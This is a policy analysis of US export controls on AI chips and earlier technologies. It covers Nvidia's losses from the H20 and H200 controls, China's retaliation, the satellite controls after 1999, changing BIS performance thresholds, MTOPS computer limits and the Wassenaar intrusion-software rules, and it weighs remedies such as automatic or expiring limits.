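Nvidia's experience with the H20 began much like that of the suppliers in the New York Fed study. When the government imposed the licence requirement in April 2025, the company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to NVIDIA (2025). It also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and supplier orders that it could not use because it had designed the H20 for China. The charge cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%. The company expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

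These three numbers cannot be added together, because the $4.5 billion is the cost of chips and parts that Nvidia had already bought or promised to buy, while the $2.5 billion and $8 billion are revenue, part of which would have gone on making the chips. Nvidia recovered only a little when the government changed its mind. According to Fortune (2025), it had a benefit of $180 million from selling some H20 stock outside China. It also made about $60 million under the licences it received that August.

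Nvidia's total quarterly revenue still rose, from $44.1 billion in the quarter that included the charge to $46.7 billion in the next and $96.2 billion a year after that. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's sales of data-centre chips to China were essentially nil in the quarter to October 2025.

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, so a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer. In a hypothetical example, if Nvidia would have made $10,000 in profit on a chip in Shanghai and makes $9,500 on it in Texas, the export control costs the company $500, not $10,000.

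The argument also applies to older chips, since the H200 needs the same kinds of scarce wafers, memory and packaging as newer ones. In March 2026, while regulatory uncertainty held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. Because the newer chips sell for more, the control may have raised Nvidia's revenue for a time.

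Nvidia's accounts fit this argument well for 2026. Its revenue kept growing by about a fifth each quarter, although it excluded AI chip sales to China from its forecasts. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the last quarter before it stopped shipping them. That was about 2% of its revenue. The company nevertheless raised its growth outlook for the next financial year to about 75%, according to *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026).

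The argument is weaker for 2025. By CNAS's own account, electricity was usually the tightest limit on AI data centres in 2024 and 2025, and chip production became the main limit only in 2026. In April 2025 a customer elsewhere might have lacked the electricity to run an extra chip, and had little reason to want an H20, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened. So a sudden control on a finished product can cost its maker billions even in a booming market, while one announced before production starts may cost very little.

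We also cannot tell from rising revenue what Nvidia would have earned with China open. In May 2025 its chief financial officer expected the Chinese market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion, about 12% of what Nvidia now expects to earn in its 2027 financial year. If TSMC had no spare capacity, Nvidia could have served that market only by supplying less to others. But the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales suggests that the trade-off was not always so strict. If all those chips had equally good buyers elsewhere, it is hard to see why Nvidia would have accepted the licence conditions. It may have been clearing older stock or maintaining relationships with Chinese customers.

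The shortage argument also undercuts Nvidia's claim, in its campaign against the GAIN AI Act, that it never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones. That claim implies Nvidia had chips to spare, so it really did lose revenue when it lost Chinese sales. If CNAS is right that chips were short, losing those sales cost Nvidia little, but making them would have left American companies with fewer chips. Lobbyists on either side can't consistently claim both that exports don't harm American buyers and that controls on them cost nothing.

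TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that chip supply would not meet demand until 2027. Once it does, a chip that cannot go to China may have no other buyer, and a control that has cost little for two years could become expensive even if the rule stays the same.

Companies that share suppliers with AI chipmakers gain nothing when AI chips are sold to a different buyer. The chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary working memory, so each AI chip leaves less memory for phones and computers. CNAS cites forecasts that the memory shortage will shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

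### Research budgets

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so losing a market could slow progress for every customer. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that American chipmakers would lose 37% of their revenue if the United States barred them from selling any chips to Chinese customers. The AI chip controls are narrower and cost the industry a much smaller share of its revenue, and most of that loss falls on a firm with plenty of money.

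In the quarter of the H20 charge, Nvidia spent $4.0 billion on research and development, 47% more than a year earlier, and $14.1 billion buying back its own shares. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its total operating expenses, which include research, so it could have afforded to do more research.

Less profitable firms might not have that choice. They are also harder to study, because companies rarely announce projects they didn't start.

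### Chinese chipmakers and Chinese retaliation

A customer that loses its supplier may help to create a new one. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Foreign companies that already sold to the listed firms earned more revenue afterwards, particularly those in countries allied with the United States. For example, ASML kept selling chipmaking machines to Chinese firms for several years while the United States restricted American technology. The Dutch government later restricted some of those sales too.

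Chinese makers of AI chips have grown quickly since 2025. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of that year was more than 40 times its level a year earlier, though from a very low base. On 28 August 2025, the day after Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China, Cambricon's shares rose by 15.7% and those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by 10.4%, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned investors that week that it could be "effectively" shut out of China's data-centre market if the US government did not approve a competitive product for sale there. Investors rushed to buy shares in two smaller Chinese designers, Moore Threads and Biren, when they listed in December 2025 and January 2026.

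Share prices reflect investors' hopes, which Chinese factories may not be able to meet. In May 2026 CNAS still judged that China had too few AI chips and that their quality was too low. American controls give Chinese designers a protected home market, but they also deny them memory and the machines to make advanced chips.

It is also unclear how much of the growth the controls caused. Beijing has subsidised its chip industry heavily since 2014, and it discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200 even after Washington allowed the sales. CNAS therefore argues that selling China more American chips would not stop it from building its own. That seems right about Beijing's intentions, but Chinese companies free to choose between good American chips and worse Chinese ones would presumably have bought fewer Chinese chips. The controls probably sped up a change that the Chinese government already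 wanted.

China has also retaliated against industries that the controls do not cover:

- In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, which at the time sold mostly ordinary memory. Micron said that about half its sales to customers headquartered in China were at risk, a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.
- In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in radar, LEDs, fibre optics and night-vision equipment. China refines almost all of the world's gallium.
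- In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, as part of the trade truce.

The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion. That is less than the accounting charge Nvidia took on the H20, but the loss would fall on different companies, many of which have no stake in AI. After China's ban, American buyers softened the effect by importing through other countries, and shipments of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply.

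China's rare-earth magnet restrictions of April 2025 did more damage, forcing Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. China imposed them in response to tariffs, not chip controls, but they show that a government chooses retaliation for its effect and has no reason to match the size of the original rule. A control on a few thousand chips could provoke a restriction on magnets that every carmaker needs. A narrower control gives the other government less to object to, but it doesn't limit how that government can retaliate.

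### American satellites after 1999

American commercial satellites offer the clearest historical warning about controlling a small product line. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, shares control of American exports with the State Department, which controls weapons under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). By 1996 the government had moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's more flexible system.

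In February of that year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped review the Chinese investigation. Members of Congress concluded that the engineers had passed on knowledge that could improve Chinese missiles, and Congress returned commercial satellites to the munitions list, effective March 1999.

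The world's satellite operators ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, but ITAR also covered the parts made for them. If a European satellite contained a single controlled American part, its owner needed American permission to resell it or launch it from China. ITAR had no exemption for parts that made up only a small share of a satellite's value. This gave European satellite makers a reason to avoid thousands of American components.

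Foreign manufacturers responded by designing products without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space built such satellites for customers who wanted to use cheap Chinese rockets, and one was launched that way in 2007. The label was not always accurate. In 2013 the State Department penalised the American supplier Aeroflex for wrongly classifying parts, some of which had ended up in satellites sold as ITAR-free.

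American firms' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. That comparison comes from a government survey, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Estimates of the lost sales differ widely:

| Estimate | Period | Lost sales per year |
|---|---|---|
| Government survey of 2007 | 2003–2006 | $588 million |
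| Government survey of 2014 | 2009–2012 | About $250 million to $500 million |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | About $2 billion |

The trade association's estimate of $21 billion over the whole period comes from Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. The association was campaigning for looser rules at the time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) gives the later government estimate, based on a compulsory survey completed by 3,780 organisations. Of the 995 that had used the export control system for space products, 35% reported losing sales. They chose from dollar ranges, and the bureau added up the lower and upper ends to estimate total losses of $988 million to $2 billion over four years. Most of these firms put their losses below $2 million, but two reported more than $100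 million each, which together is at least a fifth of the lower total.

Respondents also described how the damage spread. One firm turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite supplier because it couldn't work out whether the rules covered them. Another said that customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice". The controls had helped to create foreign competitors, according to 128 organisations, and 100 had changed their research spending. Among organisations using the system, 28% of universities had changed their research spending, compared with 9% of companies, perhaps because sharing controlled technology with a foreign student can itself require a licence. Only 19 organisations had moved production or research abroad.

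In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites off the munitions list. In 2014 the administration transferred export control of most commercial satellites and their parts to BIS, where many exports to allies no longer needed a licence. It kept the most sensitive technologies on the munitions list, and the ban on sending satellites to China remained.

It is still disputed how much of the decline the 1999 change caused. Demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecoms bust of 2000, and European manufacturers were already improving. With so few orders a year, one large contract could shift a country's market share by several points. The 2014 survey was also slanted towards finding harm. It offered respondents a list of eight harms to choose from, BIS was about to take over the licensing that the State Department was giving up, and the firms answering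 had every reason to want looser rules. Even so, hundreds of them described the same behaviour by foreign customers, including paying more to avoid American parts, which a general slump would not explain.

Supporters of the 1999 change could also point out that it did what Congress wanted. American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets, and American engineers stopped helping to investigate Chinese launch failures. Nobody has put a dollar value on whatever that kept out of China's missile programme, so it can't be compared directly with the lost sales.

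The satellite control did much more damage than its size suggests, for two reasons. The first is that it restricted sales to allies as well as to China, and those allies had capable manufacturers that it did not bind. The chip controls fall mainly on China, and nobody outside the United States and China sells AI chips on a scale close to Nvidia's. The AI Diffusion Rule would have been more like the satellite control, because it required licences for large sales to countries such as Poland and India, which would have given them a new reason to look for another supplier. The second reason is that satellites were not in short supply, so when a European operator chose a French satellite, the American factory had no waiting customer to fill the gap.

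## Keeping a rule narrow as products and thresholds change

Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list by name, so no manufacturer could escape the control by building a slightly weaker satellite. The controls on chips and computers cover products that score above a threshold, and the range of products above it changes from year to year.

Companies redesign products to score just below the limit, and ordinary products improve until some score above it. Regulators who see sales continuing just below the limit may add another test, which can catch products they meant to leave alone. Some buyers also get controlled products illegally, wherever the limit is set.

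### How BIS scores a chip

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip could theoretically do. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so BIS counts it as two. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip usually works faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so BIS multiplies by the bit length to make the scores comparable. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

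Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. The same calculation from published specifications gives the other scores below.

| Chip | MacTOPS at 16 bits | TPP | TPP per square millimetre | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 156 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 495 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s |
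| H200 | 495 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 GB/s |
| H20 | 74 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but faster and larger memory, a difference that total processing performance (TPP) does not measure.

### Redesigned chips, from the A800 to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of the measure, just below the A100's score, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

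Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s and the H100's from 900 to 400 without changing either chip's TPP, and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links did not prevent large-scale training.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped link speed as a test. That alone was enough to capture the A800 and H800, since both chips already scored above 4,800. Officials said that a new "performance density threshold" would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily, but the bureau added that threshold to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

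Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Suppose a company makes a chip with a TPP of 2,400 on 300 square millimetres. Its TPP is only half the limit of 4,800, but two of these chips together match the TPP of a restricted one. The 2023 rule still restricts the chip because its density is 8, and the rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS did not explain the 5.92 figure, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would have that density if it covered 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest chip that a factory can print in one piece.

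The 2023 rule sorted chips into three groups:

- Data-centre chips above either limit needed a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse for China.
- Somewhat weaker data-centre chips needed only advance notice to BIS. This group began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.
- Chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, and otherwise needed advance notice for China.

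The new tests also reached beyond Nvidia. DigiTimes reported that they might affect Intel's Gaudi 2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the notification limit, and a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia met both limits by keeping the H100's full 814 square millimetres of silicon and cutting its TPP by 85%. This was a much larger sacrifice than the A800 and H800 had required, so the 2023 thresholds did more than the 2022 ones to separate the Chinese version from the original.

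The H20 reads from memory faster than the H100. How fast a trained model runs often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was still a good chip for running one. When the government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, it extended the requirement to other chips that matched its memory or link speed. BIS had now added density and then memory speed to its tests, each time to close a gap in the earlier ones.

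The January 2026 rule loosened the controls by giving case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s that go directly from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The A100, H100 and H20 also fall below both limits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a TPP of roughly 36,000, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for them. The rule kept the older TPP limit of 4,800, so the eligible data-centre chips still need a licence.

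A limit of 21,000 might have encouraged companies to design new chips that scored just below it. BIS prevented this by accepting only chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this excludes designs made solely for export. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. But a chip released in 2027 cannot qualify even if it is weaker than the H200, so the rule favours companies that already had a suitable product.

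The tariff that collects the government's 25% share uses even tighter limits. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes two bands, one for chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and the other for chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The bands closely fit the H200 and the MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but falls outside because its memory is slower. Officials can write a very narrow rule by starting with the product and then choosing the numbers, but such a rule gives little indication of why the product is dangerous.

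### Computer export limits, 1992 to 2006

The United States had already spent more than a decade adjusting the speed above which it controlled computers. It controlled fast machines because they could help design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarine sensors. It measured speed by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, and embargoed countries in Tier 4 could buy almost none. Tier 2 included much of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and for a time the government set a lower limit for military buyers there than for civilian ones.

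*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, gives most of the increases below. Others come from the government's own rules, including *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), both issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002.

| Date | Tier 3 limit, MTOPS | Tier 2 limit, MTOPS |
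|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (before the tiers) | 195 |
| 1993 | 500 under the Western allies' joint controls; 2,000 under an agreement with Japan | Same |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military ones | 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from early 2000 | 20,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military from August | 33,000 |
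| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | None, after a merger with Tier 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | None |

The limit for countries such as China rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which means that it doubled about once a year.

Computer companies argued that the rules covered ordinary machines, and by 1999 this was true. *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, compared the limits with processors on the market. Motorola's G4 scored 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon 2,130, so a desktop computer with just one of these processors exceeded the 2,000 limit for military buyers in Tier 3. Apple, which used the G4, ran an advertisement joking that the government had classed its new desktop as a weapon.

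The industry also argued that foreign companies would take the sales. GAO found this less convincing because American firms and their partners dominated the world market for mid-range and high-end machines. Most of the machines also reached their buyers. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries, and only 141 of them needed a licence.

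The new limits followed the products on the market. The limits announced in 1999, 6,500 and 12,300, were slightly above the scores of 6,250 and 12,251 that Intel expected for computers with four and eight of its Pentium processors in the summer of 2000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 was high enough for a popular server with 32 of Intel's newer Itanium processors.

Officials could use these numbers to identify computers that were too common to control, but not to judge whether a computer was safe to sell. The president's 1999 report to Congress acknowledged that computers at every speed had significant military uses. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a supercomputer that scored only 958 MTOPS.

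Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by connecting several. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that engineers had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for Tier 3 countries. BIS tried to address the same problem in 2023 by adding performance density to the chip rules.

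Commerce replaced the measure on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had come to overstate ordinary computers relative to true supercomputers. It was also hard to calculate and sometimes required secret details of a machine's design. The United States and Japan had proposed the replacement to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The members accepted it unanimously in 2005.

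The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic, on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The total is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations per second. In 2006 the limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

In the guide's examples, an ordinary server with four AMD processor cores scored 0.00624, about 120 times below the limit. A company could connect thousands of these servers with standard network cables without raising the score, because the formula counted only the fastest server. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 similar processors scored 6.4, because Cray had connected them with a specially designed network. The new measure separated ordinary products from supercomputers much better, but partly by ignoring the clusters that GAO had warned about. The limit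 still had to be raised, and by October 2023 it was 29 and due to become 70.

### Whether AI chips and consumer chips can stay apart

The chip rules have taken the opposite course from the computer rules. BIS has kept the TPP limit at 4,800 while products have become faster. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said that some of its members had seen a "nearly fourfold increase" in their products' TPP over two years and expected it to keep doubling or tripling with new products. The association was commenting on the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, whose yearly allowance covered about 1,700 H100s but only about 750 Blackwell chips. It did not name the members, and it was arguing for a higher allowance, but Nvidia's published specifications show similar growth.

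The best gaming chips have already passed the limit, and Nvidia now adjusts them to rules that BIS wrote for data centres. The RTX 3090, from 2020, scores about 2,300. The RTX 4090, from 2022, scores about 5,300, so it was no longer exempt after October 2023. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, which scores about 4,700. It did the same with the RTX 5090 in 2025, and that August it replaced the Chinese version with one that had a quarter less memory bandwidth, apparently because of the controls that had followed the H20.

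The next chip down in the range, the RTX 5080, also from 2025, scores about 3,600, or three-quarters of the limit. If BIS never raises the limit, more gaming chips will cross it, and the notification requirement will cover a growing part of an ordinary consumer market.

AI functions have also spread to products far below the limit. Microsoft requires laptops with its Copilot+ label to have a processor that can do 40 trillion AI operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320. A rule that covered every chip able to run AI would now cover much of the laptop market, so only computing power still distinguishes the products that officials worry about.

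By that standard, the gap between data-centre and gaming chips has grown:

| Years | Data-centre chip | Gaming chip | Ratio of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100, 4,992 | RTX 3090, about 2,300 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | H100, 15,832 | RTX 4090, about 5,300 | 3.0 |
| 2024–2025 | Blackwell B200, about 36,000 | RTX 5090, about 6,700 | 5.4 |

This is good evidence that a regulator could still separate the two groups, but only with a threshold above 4,800. A threshold of 10,000, for example, would exempt every gaming chip in the table and still cover the H100 and B200. It would also exempt the A100, however, and a buyer with enough electricity can combine many A100s.

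Packaging has also widened the gap since 2022. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each with a TPP of about 18,000, or 2.7 times the RTX 5090's. Per piece of silicon, data-centre chips have not pulled further ahead. The gap could shrink again if makers of consumer products also start joining several powerful pieces in one package.

### Intrusion software

Some narrow rules don't use a numerical threshold. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", after researchers and journalists had found European spyware on the devices of activists in countries such as Bahrain. Only a handful of companies sold this kind of spyware to governments, so the targeted market was very small.

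The definition was based on what the software did. It covered software that was designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections and that either extracted or changed data, or altered a program's normal operation so that the program would follow outside instructions. Members agreed to control the systems that created, delivered or communicated with such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

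But security researchers do much of this in their ordinary work. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program follow outside instructions. Explaining the exploit to the program's maker in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' defences by attacking them use similar tools.

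In May 2015, BIS published a draft of the American rule that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Researchers objected that they would have to wait for permission while criminals used the same flaws. Some members of Congress also protested, and BIS withdrew the draft to start again.

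The companies that the control was meant to reach could still sell abroad with their governments' permission. The Italian spyware firm Hacking Team held a broad export licence until its government revoked it in 2016. Before that, the control burdened people it was not meant to reach more than it burdened one of its main targets.

The United States brought security specialists to help renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical information that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording on software that communicates with intrusion software to cover only command and control. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The rule allows most exports without a licence but keeps stricter requirements for buyers such as the governments of certain countries.

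Two weeks later BIS put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on its list of restricted companies. Because this measure named a seller, it required no definition of intrusion software and affected researchers much less, but a government can name only the companies it knows about.

### Remedies, and who gains from them

If the limits had updated automatically, computer companies would not have had to ask for a higher one every year or so. The closest the government came was a commitment to review the limits every six months. *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of an annual government report, describes these reviews as a way to keep the limits from covering mass-market machines. In 2023, BIS promised to review the chip controls regularly but did not set a schedule.

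An automatic rule might set the limit at twice the TPP of the best gaming chip on sale. Today that would be about 13,400, which would exempt the A100 but still cover the H100. Makers and buyers of ordinary products would gain, because they would no longer depend on officials noticing that the limit was out of date. Nvidia would also gain, because it designs the best gaming chip and could therefore influence its own limit.

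Whether an automatic increase makes sense depends on the purpose of the control. If the government wants China to stay a certain number of generations behind, the limit should rise as chips improve. If it wants to deny China a certain amount of computing power, the limit should stay where it is, since an A100 can do as many calculations today as it could in 2020. In 2022 Sullivan rejected the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Kessler defended the January 2026 rule by saying "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Under Sullivan's policy, a narrow rule covers more products every year unless officials find another way to exempt consumer products.

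An expiry date makes a rule end unless the government renews it. Firms that the rule covers gain the most, because opponents can end it just by delaying renewal. Firms just outside the rule also gain some protection against a limit that everyone has forgotten to raise. The security officials who want the rule risk losing it. But governments can avoid the deadline. When the law behind American dual-use controls expired in August 1994, the president kept the controls in force by executive order, and the computer limits of the later 1990s rested on that order.

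In 1997 Congress did nearly the opposite of giving its computer rule an expiry date. It required the president to justify any increase in the notification level in a report, then wait six months before the increase took effect. This gave opponents of looser controls time to object, but it also kept the level at 2,000 while single desktop processors were exceeding it.

Expert committees can find mistakes that officials miss. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which includes industry and government representatives, wrote the 2006 computer formula and helped BIS define TPP in 2023. Exporters had complained that the earlier chip measure relied on the word "operations", which had no agreed meaning. Firms with a seat on the committee learn of changes early and have a chance to protect their products, while smaller firms gain a formula they can calculate from public data. People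 without a seat may lose, as security researchers did when governments defined intrusion software without enough of their advice. A better formula also cannot solve every problem. By 2000 the committee had examined three alternatives to MTOPS, and GAO reported that none would have dealt with clustering.

Controlling chips by their use avoids the speed limit altogether. The 2023 exemption for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres was meant to keep the new thresholds from covering more and more consumer chips over time. This approach benefits gamers and their suppliers. The January 2026 tariff also exempts imports for uses such as research, start-ups and consumer products.

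A rule based on how a product is used shifts the burden to the people who have to establish that use. From 1996, the US government set separate computer export limits for civilian and military buyers in Tier 3 countries. A congressional committee later found that the line between private and state-owned companies in China was blurred, and in October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS) gave both groups the same limit. BIS has had similar trouble telling civilian from military buyers of chips in China, and it acknowledged in 2023 that focused controls can be more complex than broad ones. A test based on how the maker designs and markets a chip is easier to apply, because BIS can check advertisements and specifications. But that test covers only what the seller does, and a buyer can still put a gaming chip in a data centre.
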